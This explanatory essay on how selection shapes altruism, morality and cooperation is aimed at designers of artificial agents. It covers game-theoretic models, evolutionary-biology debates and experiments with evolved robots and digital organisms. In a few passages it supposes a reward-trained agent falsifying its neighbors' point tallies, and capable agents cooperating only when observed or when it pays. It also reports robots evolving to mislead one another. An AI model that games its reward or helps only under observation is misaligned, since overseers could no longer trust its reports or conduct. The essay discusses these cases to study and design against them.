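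Designers don't need to settle this, but they can give every member of a group the group's average score, an option natural populations rarely have. In pairs, helping then spreads even with random partners, because a helper no longer scores lower than a partner who doesn't help. The signal is weaker in large groups, because an act of help raises the average by 1 in a pair but by only 0.02 in a group of a hundred.

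### Letting agents inherit preferences

The agents discussed so far either inherited their behavior or learned it from a fixed selfish goal. The DeepMind agent instead inherited a reward network and used it to learn how to act. Economists call this the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered in 1992. An agent's preferences determine its actions, its actions determine its fitness, and its fitness determines how many agents inherit its preferences. Preferences change slowly enough for behavior to settle between changes, as in the outer and inner loops of the DeepMind experiment.

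The preferences can be anything. An agent may want to earn points, help its neighbors, avoid inequality or take revenge.

Whether selection favors a preference for helping depends largely on whether agents can see each other's preferences. Suppose a new type that wants to help only its own type appears in a population of randomly paired defectors. If preferences are visible, two newcomers who meet recognize each other and earn 2 points each. They lose nothing against the defectors, so the type spreads. If preferences are hidden, newcomers can't tell whom to help, so they either help everyone and lose points or help nobody and behave like the defectors. A newcomer that cares about everybody does badly whether or not preferences are visible, because defectors take its help and give nothing back.

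Selection can also favor aggressive preferences when others can see them. Alger and Weibull mention a result about two firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. A manager whose contract rewards sales as well as profits will produce more than one who cares only about profits. If the rival firm knows about the contract, it cuts its own production, and the first firm earns higher profits than it would have if its manager had cared only about profits. A known preference works as a commitment, which can be advantageous whether the preference is aggressive or kind.

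Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed in 2007 that when preferences are fully visible, any stable outcome must be efficient, which in the donation game means mutual help. They also showed that when preferences are hidden and partners are random, a stable outcome must be an equilibrium of the underlying payoffs, in which no player could earn more by changing its own action. In the donation game, the only such equilibrium is mutual refusal. Artificial agents could make their preferences visible by publishing their reward networks, but they would need to prove that they actually use the published networks.

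### A partly Kantian preference

Alger and Weibull kept preferences hidden and dropped the assumption of random partners. They measure assortment by $\sigma$, the probability that a member of a very rare type meets another of its type, which plays the same role as $r$. Their main result is that selection favors agents that maximize

$$(1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,y) + \kappa\,\pi(x,x), \qquad \text{with } \kappa = \sigma.$$

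Here $\pi(x,y)$ is the payoff from playing $x$ against a partner that plays $y$. The first term is self-interest. The second is the payoff the agent would get if its partner also chose $x$. Alger and Weibull call the second term morality, after Kant's instruction to act only on principles one could want everyone to follow. An agent with $\kappa = 0$ is purely selfish, and an agent with $\kappa = 1$ always does what would be best if everyone did it. Alger and Weibull call this whole family of preferences *homo moralis*.

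To see why selection picks out $\kappa = \sigma$, consider a few newcomers who play $y$ in a population that plays $x$. They meet residents with probability $1-\sigma$ and each other with probability $\sigma$, so they earn

$$(1-\sigma)\,\pi(y,x) + \sigma\,\pi(y,y).$$

Residents with $\kappa = \sigma$ have already maximized this same expression in choosing $x$, because their preference happens to rank actions by how well a rare newcomer would do by taking them. Newcomers can therefore match the residents at best, and if the best choice is unique, any that act differently earn less.

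Payoffs determine what such an agent does, but its degree of morality, $\kappa$, depends only on matching. If a designer increases the payoff for helping, agents will help more, but selection will favor the same $\kappa$ as before. To get agents with a higher $\kappa$, the designer has to change who meets whom.

The degree of morality can also differ between partners. If agents belong to visible groups and a new preference appears in only one group, agents with that preference meet each other only within their group, so selection favors no morality toward outsiders. In the business-school example, graduates who can't tell where others studied should have a $\kappa$ of about 0.2 toward everyone. If they can tell, it should be about 0.39 toward classmates and zero toward everyone else.

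### The Kantian and the altruist

An altruist cares about its partner's payoff. Economists usually write its utility as $\pi(x,y) + \alpha\,\pi(y,x)$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on the partner's payoff. A partly Kantian agent considers what would happen to itself if everyone made the same choice it does, and it places no value on its partner's payoff.

The Kantian and the altruist behave identically in the donation game. Helping lowers the Kantian's actual payoff, which has weight $1-\kappa$, by $c$. It raises the payoff in the imagined case where both help, which has weight $\kappa$, by $b - c$. The total change is $-(1-\kappa)c + \kappa(b-c) = \kappa b - c$. For the altruist the change is $\alpha b - c$, as it was for the earlier agents that valued a partner's gain. Each helps when its weight times the benefit exceeds the cost, whatever its partner does. Replacing either weight with $\sigma$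 gives Hamilton's rule again.

They can differ when the amount an agent gives up by cooperating depends on what its partner does. In one such prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a cooperator paired with a defector gets 0 while the defector gets 5. Both agents have a weight of 0.6 and must choose one action outright.

| Partner's action | Kantian cooperates | Kantian defects | Altruist cooperates | Altruist defects |
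|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | **3** | 2.6 | 4.8 | **5** |
| Defects | **1.8** | 1 | **3** | 1.6 |

Against a cooperator, the Kantian cooperates. Defecting would earn it 5, but only 1 if both defected, so it values defecting at 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6, less than the 3 it gets from cooperating. The altruist cares about its partner's payoff but still defects against a cooperator, because it gains 2 points and counts its partner's loss of 3 as only 1.8. It cooperates with a defector, because it gives up 1 point and counts its partner's gain of 4 as 2.4.

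Nobody could have predicted this by watching these agents play the donation game, because both help every time, no matter how many rounds they play. Varying $b$ and $c$ would reveal the size of the weight but not what it applies to. Similarly, a rich agent that shares with a poor one may care about the poor agent, or it may favor a rule of sharing because it could have been the poor one. Alger and Weibull show that their agent gives for the second reason. Telling the two motives apart requires a game in which they lead to different actions, and even then a difference in behavior only rules out certain formulas. Deciding whether an agent that fits the altruist's formula values anyone for their own sake depends partly on psychological arguments about how motives work.

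People are sometimes better off dealing with a selfish person than with a Kantian. In an example that Alger and Weibull credit to Ariel Rubinstein, two people meet at a narrow door. If one goes first and the other waits, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both go or both wait, neither gets anything. In a country where everyone always tries to go first, a selfish visitor waits, because 1 is better than nothing, and so does an altruist. The local person then gets 2. A full Kantian flips a coin, because that is the best rule if both people follow it, and the local person gets only 1 on average.

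### Criticism of the result

Alger and Weibull suggest that selection with hidden preferences favors morality over altruism when the two differ. Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, argue that it does not. Their example is a public-goods game in which two players choose how much to contribute. When contributions add up, a player who gives $x$ and whose partner gives $y$ earns $2(x+y) - x^2$. Two selfish players each contribute 1 and earn 3. Two altruists or two Kantians each contribute 1.5 and earn 3.75 if the weight they put on altruism or morality is one half.

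Akdeniz and colleagues then make the two contributions more and more interchangeable, until only the larger one matters. Contributing equally becomes wasteful, and each player prefers to do something different from the other. At an intermediate stage, altruists no longer have an equilibrium in which everyone contributes the same fixed amount, and eventually Kantians don't either. Alger and Weibull define a preference as stable if it beats newcomers in every equilibrium, so when there are no equilibria, a preference counts as stable without beating any newcomers.

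An obvious fix is to let players randomize. The Kantian preference then needs a more exact definition, and Akdeniz and colleagues consider two. Under the first, a Kantian asks what would happen if its partner took the same action, and altruists can invade whenever the two types behave differently. Under the second, a Kantian asks what would happen if its partner chose actions with the same probabilities. Kantians are then safe from invasion, but every equilibrium among them is also an equilibrium among altruists with the same weight.

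The prisoner's dilemma above shows both possibilities. With assortment at 0.6, to match the weights, Kantians who imagine their partner taking the same action always cooperate and earn 3. Rare altruists among them cooperate about 79 percent of the time and earn 3.016, so they spread. When they take over, average payoffs fall from 3 to 2.86. But Kantians who imagine their partner using the same probabilities cooperate seven times out of eight, as do altruists in a population of their own. The difference in the table therefore holds only for agents that can't randomize. Alger and Weibull's theorem doesn't cover those agents, because it requires a continuous range of choices, such as probabilities.

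Altruists and Kantians still behave differently when a population is stuck with a bad convention. Suppose two agents earn 1 each if both use system A, 2 each if both use system B, and nothing if they differ, and everyone currently uses A. An altruist with a weight of 0.6 stays with A, because switching alone would leave both it and its partner with nothing. A Kantian with the same weight switches, because it values using B at 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, more than the 1 it gets from A. With assortment of 0.6, newcomers who use B earn 1.2 on average and take over. Altruists would do just as well as Kantians if everyone already used B.

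The published theorem also has a smaller error. Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, found a newcomer that switches at random between contributing 1.45 and 1.55 and earns 3.7512 where the residents earn 3.75. They repair the theorem by restricting which newcomers it covers. The disagreement about altruism matters more for design, but it doesn't change the conclusion that assortment sets the size of the weight in these models. Assortment doesn't generally determine whether the weight is on a partner's welfare or on a rule.

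Several assumptions limit how far either side's results apply to artificial agents. Alger and Weibull study pairs in a large population, where new preferences appear one at a time and are very rare. Their agents can't choose their partners or imitate another type's signals. They also know how common each type is and respond to it perfectly, whereas a neural network may stop learning well short of the best response. A population of fifty also can't contain a type as rare as the model assumes, since a single newcomer is 2 percent of it.

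Akdeniz and colleagues' 2020 review of data across species found mixed evidence at best that human morality arose in this way. Members of human groups aren't unusually closely related, although culture gives people other ways to meet those like themselves. Humans also behave morally toward people with whom they have no assortment. And they are better than other animals at working out what others want, so a theory of hidden preferences fits them poorly.

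## Whether selection yields concern for others or only cooperation that pays

The models so far show how much help selection favors, but most don't specify the motive for helping. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued in *Unto Others* (1998) that selection probably gave us some concern for others as an end in itself. The rival position, which draws on Trivers, is that selection produces agents that help when doing so benefits them and are good at noticing when it doesn't.

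### A parent's motives

Sober and Wilson's main case is a parent whose child needs care. One parent wants the child to be well, and that is enough to make it act. Another wants only pleasure, and looks after the child because it expects to feel better if the child is well. The two usually do the same thing, but the second parent must also predict that helping will feel better than anything else it could do. Suppose both parents notice the child's needs 95 percent of the time, and the pleasure-seeker makes the right prediction 90 percent of the time. Then the first parent helps on 95 percent of occasions and the second on about 86 percent.

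Selection favors the more reliable parent unless its motive takes more resources to build or run. Sober and Wilson think the difference is small, because a pleasure-seeking parent must already be able to want its child to be well as a means to pleasure, and wanting the same thing for its own sake takes little new machinery. They expect parents to want both pleasure and their child's well-being, since a parent with both motives still has one when the other fails.

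Stephen Stich (2007), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, finds none of Sober and Wilson's evolutionary arguments for altruism convincing. The one he considers most powerful assumes that a selfish agent decides by ordinary reasoning, which bad evidence can mislead. But brains also hold belief-like states that evidence doesn't change, much as an optical illusion persists after one has measured the lines. A selfish parent could have a fixed belief of this kind that looking after its child will make it feel better. It would then be as reliable as a parent that cares about the child for its own sake, though its ultimate motive would still be selfish.

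Armin Schulz (2011), in *Sober & Wilson's evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism*, defends those arguments. He argues that some of Stich's objections rest on a confusion and that the others don't support conclusions as strong as Stich draws. In later work Schulz put more weight on speed, because an agent that helps without first working out what it stands to gain can often decide faster and with less attention.

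The difference between Stich's parent and Sober and Wilson's could show up in artificial agents after further training. An agent of Stich's kind helps because it overestimates its own reward from helping and can't correct the estimate. If engineers later retrain the part of the agent that makes the estimate, the helping stops. An agent of Sober and Wilson's kind values its partner's gain, so it has no such error to correct. It's unclear which kind a reward network like the one in the Cleanup agents has trained, because the agent may have learned to want its neighbors fed or to want a high number from the network. One could test this by letting the agent falsify the tallies of its neighbors' points, which an agent that wants only the number would do.

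Parental care is also an easy case. Susan Blackmore, in her *Review of Unto Others*, calls it the least peculiar kind of human caring and the best explained by standard evolutionary arguments. A child carries half its parent's genes, and helping it nearly always raises the parent's fitness, so a parent gains little by checking whether it will. Help for strangers is a harder case because much of it may bring the helper no benefit.

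### Why selection rewards discrimination

In *The evolution of reciprocal altruism*, Trivers (1971) models how selection can favor help between unrelated individuals and act against cheaters. He applies the model to birds' warning cries, to human friendship and exchange, and to fish that eat parasites off larger fish. The larger fish could eat the cleaner afterward, but it benefits more from returning to be cleaned again.

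In his human example, a drowning man has a one-in-two chance of dying if no one helps him. If a bystander jumps in, there is a one-in-twenty chance that both drown, and otherwise both live. If the rescued man later returns the favor, each has faced two risks of one in twenty instead of one risk of one in two. But a man who accepts the rescue and later stays on the bank has faced only one risk of one in twenty. Rescuing therefore spreads only if rescuers can recognize such people and stop helping them.

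Trivers explained many human emotions as adaptations for regulating reciprocal help. Gratitude directs help toward people who have helped before, and suspicion and moral anger withdraw it from cheats. These feelings can be sincere. A friend may want our welfare for its own sake and still stop wanting it after we betray him. Trivers's account of when people help is therefore compatible with Sober and Wilson's account of what people want when they help. However, concern that the right cue can switch off gives a designer little more security than no concern at all.

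The argument for discrimination can be put as a comparison of costs. Suppose a share $u$ of the occasions for helping bring nothing back, so that help on those occasions just loses $c$. On the others, the helper comes out ahead by $g$. One agent always helps. Another pays $k$ per occasion to check, avoids all the wasted help, and wrongly refuses a share $e$ of the worthwhile occasions. Always helping is better when

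$$uc < k + e(1-u)g.$$

The left side is the loss that checking prevents, and the right side is the loss from the effort of checking and from its mistakes. In the donation game, helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1, but the helper gains a net 2 if the partner returns the help once. If help is wasted on half the occasions, checking saves 0.5 per occasion, so even a crude check is worthwhile. Selection then favors agents that choose whom to help, and digital organisms have evolved to direct help to relatives in this way.

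Suppose helping gains an agent 2 units on a worthwhile occasion and loses it 1 on a wasted one. If only one occasion in twenty is wasted, checking first saves an average of 0.05 units per occasion. A check that takes no effort but wrongly refuses 3 percent of the worthwhile occasions loses 0.057, so the agent does better to help everyone. *The Evolution of Altruism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out this middle view. If our ancestors seldom met outsiders, most of the help they gave went to relatives or to people who could return it, and a simple, undiscriminating concern may have been more advantageous than a selective one. Someone who now sends money to UNICEF for children in Darfur is acting on that concern, though it no longer helps to spread their genes. Our taste for fatty food has also outlasted the conditions that favored it, with less happy results.

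The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes evolutionary explanations of altruism as largely speculative, because a model of how altruism could have evolved isn't evidence that it did evolve that way. Someone who donates to strangers, for example, may be acting on values he reached by moral reflection rather than on an evolved disposition. In *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, Stich (2015) raises the related possibility that evolution gave humans a general capacity to absorb their society's norms and follow them as ends in themselves. Any ultimate concern for others would then come from culture. Artificial agents selected for that capacity would adopt whatever norms their society happened to have.

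### Commitment and the mimic

The remaining models try to explain why people help even when they could see that it doesn't pay. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argues that emotions commit people to dealing honestly and that others can see these emotions. A person who would feel terrible about cheating is worth having as a business partner. If the signs of conscience are visible, honest people can find each other and leave cheats to deal among themselves.

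Checking for the signs takes effort, which limits how far cooperation can spread. Suppose that in the donation game, inspecting a possible partner lowers an agent's payoff by 0.3, and that a cooperator who inspects always finds another cooperator and earns 1.7. A cooperator that accepts any partner earns $3h - 1$ on average, where $h$ is the share of cooperators in the population, so inspecting is better when $h$ is below 90 percent. Cooperators then inspect, defectors can only play each other, and cooperation spreads. Once $h$ passes 90 percent, cooperators stop inspecting and defectors do well again. The population therefore settles near 90 percent cooperators, and the remaining 10 percent or so keep defecting.

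Selection should also favor an individual that shows the signs of conscience and then cheats. Frank replies that some signs are hard to fake because people have little voluntary control over their faces and voices. In his experiments with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, students who had talked with strangers for half an hour predicted better than chance which of them would defect. That is some evidence that people can read each other, but people can beat chance and still be fooled often, and a gene for better acting would have had a very long time to spread. Another criticism is that sincere feelings may not last, since people could have evolved to love a partner truly and then fall out of love as soon as a better one appears.

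### Cooperating without looking

In *Cooperate without looking*, Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) replace the visible emotion with agreeing to help without first asking how much work it will take, which may be harder to fake. People trust a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper more than one who first asks how many pages it has, because asking shows that the colleague's help depends on the answer.

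In their model, the envelope game, player 1 receives an envelope in each round that contains the size of the temptation to defect. Player 1 chooses whether to open it, then cooperates or defects. Player 2 sees both choices and decides whether to continue the relationship. The following numbers are one example that satisfies the model's assumptions. Cooperation earns each player 1 point per round. Player 1 usually earns 2 points by defecting, but one time in ten earns 20. Every defection makes player 2 lose 12 points. If player 2 continues, there is a 90 percent chance of another round, so a relationship that never breaks down is worth 10 points on average to each player.

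If player 1 opens the envelope and finds 20, player 1 will take it, because 20 is more than 10. Player 2 loses about 1.6 points on average with a partner who cooperates only when temptation is low, and would do better with no partner. Suppose player 2 instead leaves anyone who opens an envelope. Player 1 can still open it and defect, but must decide to do so before knowing whether it holds 2 or 20. Doing so yields 3.8 on average, less than the 10 from never looking. Cooperation that would break down if player 1 looked is therefore stable when player 1 doesn't look.

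Hoffman and colleagues also let strategies spread by the replicator equation, starting from 10,000 random mixtures at each of fifty payoff values. Where the payoffs allowed it, some populations settled on cooperating without looking. Others ended with player 1 always defecting and player 2 almost always leaving, which is stable at any payoffs. Not looking could survive only if enough player 2s would leave if player 1 looked.

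The model explains why friends dislike keeping count of favors, why people distrust politicians who consult pollsters before taking a position, and why it is shocking even to consider selling a child. The three researchers also conclude that authentic altruism is possible, because someone who considers only the benefits to others earns trust that outweighs the occasional disaster.

The game doesn't fully support that conclusion. Selection in the game favors not knowing what cooperation sacrifices, so an agent that had no idea would do as well as one that cared. The cooperation is also conditional in the long run. If the rare temptation were worth more than 82 points, blind defection would average more than 10 and not looking would no longer be advantageous. Hoffman and colleagues accept that love is conditional in a similar way. They expect people to ignore a single temptation but to fall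 out of love after a lasting change in their prospects, such as unexpected success.

The model also works only if others can see whether someone looks at the cost of helping before deciding. In people this is often visible, since deliberation slows the reply, widens the pupils and prompts questions. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested the signaling theory in economic games where one person could check the cost of helping before deciding, and a second person then chose how far to trust the first. People checked less often when the second person would know whether they had, and those who helped without checking won more trust. This supports the theory but weakens the idea that such people don't calculate, because some of them skipped checking only when it would be observed.

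### Meeting once or many times

People also cooperate in laboratory games with anonymous strangers they will never meet again. Andrew Delton, Max Krasnow, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby proposed in 2011 that this comes from uncertainty about whether an encounter will be repeated. In their simulations, some encounters happened once and others were repeated, and agents had only an unreliable cue to which kind they faced. Selection acted on how readily agents cooperated given their belief about this. Agents evolved to cooperate often even when they correctly judged that they would probably not meet the partner again.

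Defecting in a repeated encounter loses far more than cooperating in a one-time encounter. Suppose a repeated encounter lasts ten rounds of the donation game and the partner plays tit-for-tat. Cooperating earns 20 if the encounter is repeated and 2 if it happens once, while defecting throughout earns 3 either way. Cooperating earns more on average whenever the chance of repetition is above one in eighteen, about 5.6 percent, so even an agent that is 90 percent sure it will never see its partner again should cooperate.

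Matthew Zefferman objected in 2014 that the result depends on which strategies the agents can use. In the donation game, for example, an agent can defect in the first round and, if there is a second, accept one defection in return and cooperate from then on. This strategy earns 3 in a single encounter and 18 in a repeated one, which beats cooperating from the start unless the chance of repetition is above one third. With this strategy available, generosity toward strangers requires much more doubt about whether they will return. Zefferman prefers the explanation that humans evolved to learn whichever norms succeed in their own society, which is close to Stich's suggestion.

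Adam Bear and David Rand's 2016 model explicitly includes the effort of finding out which kind of game an agent is playing. Each agent faces a mixture of one-shot games and games where reciprocity makes cooperation advantageous. Acting on intuition takes no effort, but the intuitive response is the same in both kinds of game. Deliberating reveals which kind it is, but the effort lowers the agent's payoff by an amount that varies from one occasion to the next. Selection adjusts the intuitive response and the largest reduction an agent will accept in order to deliberate.

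In Bear and Rand's model, when games with reciprocity are rare, selection favors agents that defect by intuition and never deliberate. When such games are common enough, it favors agents that cooperate by intuition, deliberate when doing so uses up few points, and defect if they discover that the game is one-shot. For example, if four games in five involve reciprocity and helping takes 1 point from the helper, deliberation saves 1 point one time in five, so an agent benefits from deliberating only when it uses up less than 0.2 points. If deliberation is equally likely to use up any amount from 0 to 1 point, the agent deliberates a fifth of the time and cooperates in 80 percent of one-shot games. Selection in the model never favors agents that deliberation makes more cooperative.

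Kristian Myrseth and Conny Wollbrant criticized the model for leaving out altruism. Its agents deliberate only to find their own best payoff, so it can't describe someone who thinks it over and still helps. The evidence that human intuition is cooperative has also weakened. Rand had earlier found that people gave more when they had to decide within ten seconds. When 21 laboratories repeated the experiment in 2017, hurried participants gave about as much as the rest. A difference appeared only after the researchers excluded everyone who had missed the time limit, and that exclusion can itself create one.

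### When the agent gets better at telling

An agent that becomes more capable will presumably get better at judging when cooperation pays. The table shows the effect in the examples above.

| Account | What changes | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Frank | Inspecting a partner costs 0.03 instead of 0.3 | The share of cooperators rises from 90 to 99 percent |
| Hoffman and colleagues | Player 1 can look without being seen | Player 1 takes the 20 points whenever they appear |
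| Delton and colleagues | The cue is right 95 percent of the time instead of 90, with half of encounters repeated | The agent stops cooperating when the cue indicates a single encounter |
| Bear and Rand | Deliberating costs at most 0.2 instead of 1 | Cooperation in one-shot games falls from 80 percent to zero |

Better judgment is purely helpful only in Frank's account, where agents get better at judging each other. If they also get better at faking signs of conscience, those signs become worthless and the gain disappears. In Trivers's theory, better judgment both helps and hurts. Detecting cheats more accurately makes reciprocity safer, but agents also learn which partners can never repay them.

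A person needs a few seconds to weigh a temptation and may blush, but a program can easily estimate what it would lose by choosing each option before it replies, without showing that it has done so. Language models that reason at length before choosing often cooperate less, which is the direction Bear and Rand's model predicts, although the language models didn't evolve under the conditions it describes.

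Sober and Wilson's argument, by contrast, implies that terminal concern would keep an agent helping others as its judgment improves, but would not protect that disposition against further selection. Suppose an agent acquires terminal concern during selection, and selection then stops. As the agent becomes more capable, it will see more clearly that some of its help brings nothing back, but it will still help because it never did so for the return. An agent that cooperated only because it couldn't tell which help would be returned will stop giving help that isn't. If selection continues while judgment improves, however, the caring agent loses points whenever its help brings nothing back, and its more selective rivals leave more copies.

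### When concern is the cheaper solution

A designer who wants terminal concern can change each term of the inequality. Wasted help becomes rare if partners are copies of one another or keep meeting for a long time. Wrongly refusing to help lowers fitness more if relationships are valuable and partners don't forgive a refusal. Checking lowers fitness more if agents have little time to decide, no cue to when a relationship will end, and partners that can see them checking and leave. These conditions have to last until selection ends, because an agent with more computing power loses less by checking.

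These settings favor agents that help without checking for a return, but such agents may be following a habit. Agents that always clean the river do well as long as that is the help their partners need. To favor concern over habit, the designer has to vary what partners need, so that an agent can help reliably only by working out what would be good for them. Even then, the agent may value a rule of helping rather than the partner, as a Kantian agent does.

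Caring agents are harder to select for when they compete with selfish agents that correctly calculate when helping serves their own ends. If helping always benefits the helper in the selection environment, both kinds of agent help equally often and differ only in the effort the selfish one spends calculating. Concern has a larger advantage when the benefit comes late and indirectly. Suppose an act of help benefits the helper through a chain of ten events, and a selfish agent foresees each with 95 percent accuracy. It foresees the whole chain about 60 percent of the time and misses the other occasions to help. A caring agent only needs to see that its partner would benefit. But if the selfish agent's accuracy rises to 99.9 percent per event, it misses only about one occasion in a hundred, and concern has almost no advantage left for selection to act on.

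## Digital organisms and robots

Researchers can evolve simulated robots and self-copying computer programs dozens of times, changing one setting at a time, whereas they can't rerun human evolution with different partners to see which emotions result. Because these agents are very simple, it is easy to find out which setting caused a behavior, but they have little that could count as a motive.

### Robots that share food

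*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) simulated groups of eight small wheeled robots in an arena with eight food items. A robot that pushed an item to the white wall could either keep a reward of $c$ or share, in which case it got nothing and the other seven robots split a reward of $b$.

A small neural network controls each robot. Its inputs come from four distance sensors and two sensors that look at the walls. Two of its three outputs set the speeds of the wheels, and the third determines whether the robot shares the food it delivers. The robot's 33 genes are the network's weights, which don't change during the robot's life.

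Waibel and colleagues controlled relatedness ($r$) by putting copies of the same robot in a group. For example, a group might contain three copies of one robot, three of a second and two of a third. Two members picked at random are copies of each other one time in four, so $r$ is about 0.25. The researchers combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit and ran each of the 25 combinations 20 times. Each run had 200 groups, began with random genes and lasted 500 generations.

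Robots evolved to share most of their food when relatedness, $r$, was greater than the cost-to-benefit ratio, $c/b$, and to share little when it was smaller. Unrelated robots kept nearly all their food even when sharing would have given the others a hundred times what the sharer lost. With the same payoffs, robots in groups with a relatedness of 0.25 shared most of theirs. When $r$ equaled $c/b$, robots still shared about half their food on average, as they had at the start, but results varied widely between runs, with more than ten times the variance of the other treatments. A designer who sets relatedness close to this threshold therefore can't reliably predict how much the robots will share.

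The treatments differed only in relatedness and payoffs, so these must have caused the differences in sharing. The mathematics usually assumes that genes have small and independent effects, but here a single medium-sized mutation changed a robot's foraging success by more than a quarter in over 40 percent of cases, so the result wasn't guaranteed. The researchers did build in another usual assumption, that the benefits of help add up, so two robots that shared never achieved more together than they would have separately.

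The experiment provides no evidence about caring. "Altruism" here is the proportion of delivered items that a robot shares, which one output of its network determines. The robot has no sensor for other robots' points and its network has no memory, so it has no information about whether its sharing benefited anyone. It also can't distinguish its copies from other robots. The reward network in the Cleanup agents at least received the other players' points as an input.

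Altruism in robots can involve more than one output, however. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes groups of ten robots that could push small tokens alone, each earning a point for the robot that pushed it, or large tokens that took at least two robots and earned a point for everyone in the group. According to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (2024), unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, while related robots worked together on the large ones. The related robots had to find a large token and push it together, but they still needed no information about what their groupmates gained.

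### How scores turn into copies

Waibel and colleagues copied robots in proportion to their scores. Many evolutionary programs instead select agents by rank, or hold tournaments in which they draw a few agents at random and copy the best. In *Selection methods regulate evolution of cooperation in digital evolution*, Lichocki, Floreano and Keller (2013) found that the choice of method changes how closely related agents must be for cooperation to evolve. They derived the relatedness thresholds mathematically, then checked them by evolving populations of 1,000 agents for 1,000 generations, with 30 runs for every combination of settings. Each agent had a single gene, for cooperating or defecting.

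The table applies their formulas to the donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1.

| Which agents leave copies | Helpers spread among defectors when $r$ is | Defectors spread among helpers when $r$ is |
|---|---|---|
| All, in proportion to score | above 0.33 | below 0.33 |
| All, in proportion to rank | above 0.5 | below 0.5 |
| The best of 2 drawn at random | above 0.5 | below 0.5 |
| The best of 5 drawn at random | above 0.2 | below 0.8 |
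| The top 80 percent, with equal chances | above 0.8 | below 0.2 |

Tournaments of five show where these numbers come from. If the program holds one tournament for each place in the next generation, an agent takes part in five on average. A rare helper among defectors meets another helper with probability $r$. It then scores 2 while nearly all the defectors score 0, so it wins its five tournaments and leaves five copies. Otherwise it meets a defector, scores −1 and leaves none. It therefore leaves $5r$ copies on average, and helpers spread when this is more than one, which means $r$ is above 0.2. A rare defector among helpers exploits its partner with probability $1-r$ and then wins its tournaments. It leaves $5(1-r)$ copies on average, so defectors spread when $r$ is below 0.8. Between 0.2 and 0.8, the population ends up as a mixture.

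Tournament selection depends only on the order of the scores, so making help ten times as valuable doesn't affect whether it evolves. The same is true of ranking, and of copying the top 80 percent with equal chances. Under the last rule, neither helpers nor defectors can invade a population of the other type when $r$ is between 0.2 and 0.8. To get more cooperation under any of these rules, a designer has to change the matching or the copying.

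### Lights near food

A robot can also help by giving information. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, put colonies of ten robots in an arena with food and poison and let them switch on a light that the others could see. According to *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* (2020), the task did little to encourage communication, but the robots couldn't tell the food from the poison, and they performed significantly better once they had evolved to signal.

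Floreano and colleagues varied whether colonies consisted of genetically similar or unrelated robots, and whether selection acted on individual robots or on whole colonies. Each treatment had 100 colonies and 20 separate runs. They measured a colony's signaling strategy by how often its robots lit up near food and near poison. A robot can light up often in both places without understanding how its light affects other robots.

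Robots readily evolved useful signals when they were genetically similar or when selection acted on colonies. Unrelated robots under individual selection evolved to mislead each other, and their colonies performed worse. The models of assortment and group scoring would predict this.

Honest colonies developed different signaling systems, some more efficient than others, and switching from a poor system to a better one was hard. If robots already move toward light because it indicates food, a mutant that lights up near poison attracts others to the poison, even if warning about poison would work better once every robot did it. Selecting for honesty therefore doesn't guarantee the most useful signaling system.

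*The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) examines how robots come to withhold information. At first the robots evolved to find food while emitting blue light at random. They spent more time near the food, so the light was brightest there and other robots could follow it. Because the robots were competing for the food, those that did not emit light near it did better.

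Discover's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* reports that after around 500 generations, about 60 percent of the robots never emitted light near food, but about 10 percent still did so most of the time. A third were strongly drawn to the light and another third avoided it. As fewer robots lit up near food, the light became a poorer guide to it and attracted fewer competitors, so concealment lost its advantage before it became complete.

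These robots' fitness depended on finding food. Nobody rewarded secrecy, but it evolved because the robots competed with each other. Their networks have no intention to deceive. The robots evolved to switch on a light less often in certain places, and a designer could make them evolve to switch it on more often there by changing who shares the food.

### Talking to family

An older experiment shows that how agents move between groups also matters. In *Altruism in the Evolution of Communication* (1994), David Ackley and Michael Littman looked for conditions in which truthful speech evolves even though it does not benefit the speaker. Their solution was to have individuals talk mostly to potential mates, so that listeners are usually relatives.

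Omri Tal's 1998 seminar notes on the paper describe a grid of 128 by 128 groups with eight individuals in each, about 131,000 in all. Every individual has a network of 32 on-off units that links what it sees and hears to how it moves and signals. The signals have no meaning at the start. Individuals can't see far, but members of a group face the same arrangement of food and predators, so one can use what another has seen. The best possible score without communication is −12.

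Ackley and Littman tried two kinds of migration. "Wind" carried randomly chosen individuals into neighboring groups. At a "festival", individuals from nearby groups competed on their scores to become parents, and the child moved to a new group. With wind alone, some individuals communicated well enough to score 42, but the average stayed slightly below −12. With both, communicators scoring 58 appeared, but individuals who scored only −12 soon disrupted them. With festivals alone, the best communicators reached 142, and the population became stable after about 100,000 simulated days.

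Tal's notes suggest that wind helped cheats because it put them into groups of honest speakers regardless of their scores. With festivals, a single disruptive individual generally couldn't enter a successful group and destroy it. Some movement is still necessary, because otherwise a group that has developed a good system can't spread it. Each model was run only once or twice, so these results are much weaker evidence than those of Waibel and colleagues, who repeated every treatment 20 times.

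### Recognizing a helper

Digital organisms in Avida, a program used to study evolution, can choose whom to help, unlike the robots in the sharing experiment. Each organism is a list of computer instructions that copies itself, with occasional errors, into a nearby cell of a grid. Organisms that run faster take over more cells.

In *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting*, Clune, Goldsby and colleagues (2010) added instructions that let organisms donate energy. Energy makes an organism run faster, and each donation takes 5 units from the donor and gives the recipient 50. Each experiment had 50 runs on a grid of 3,600 cells. The runs started with organisms that never donated, and donations were capped at 100 per organism.

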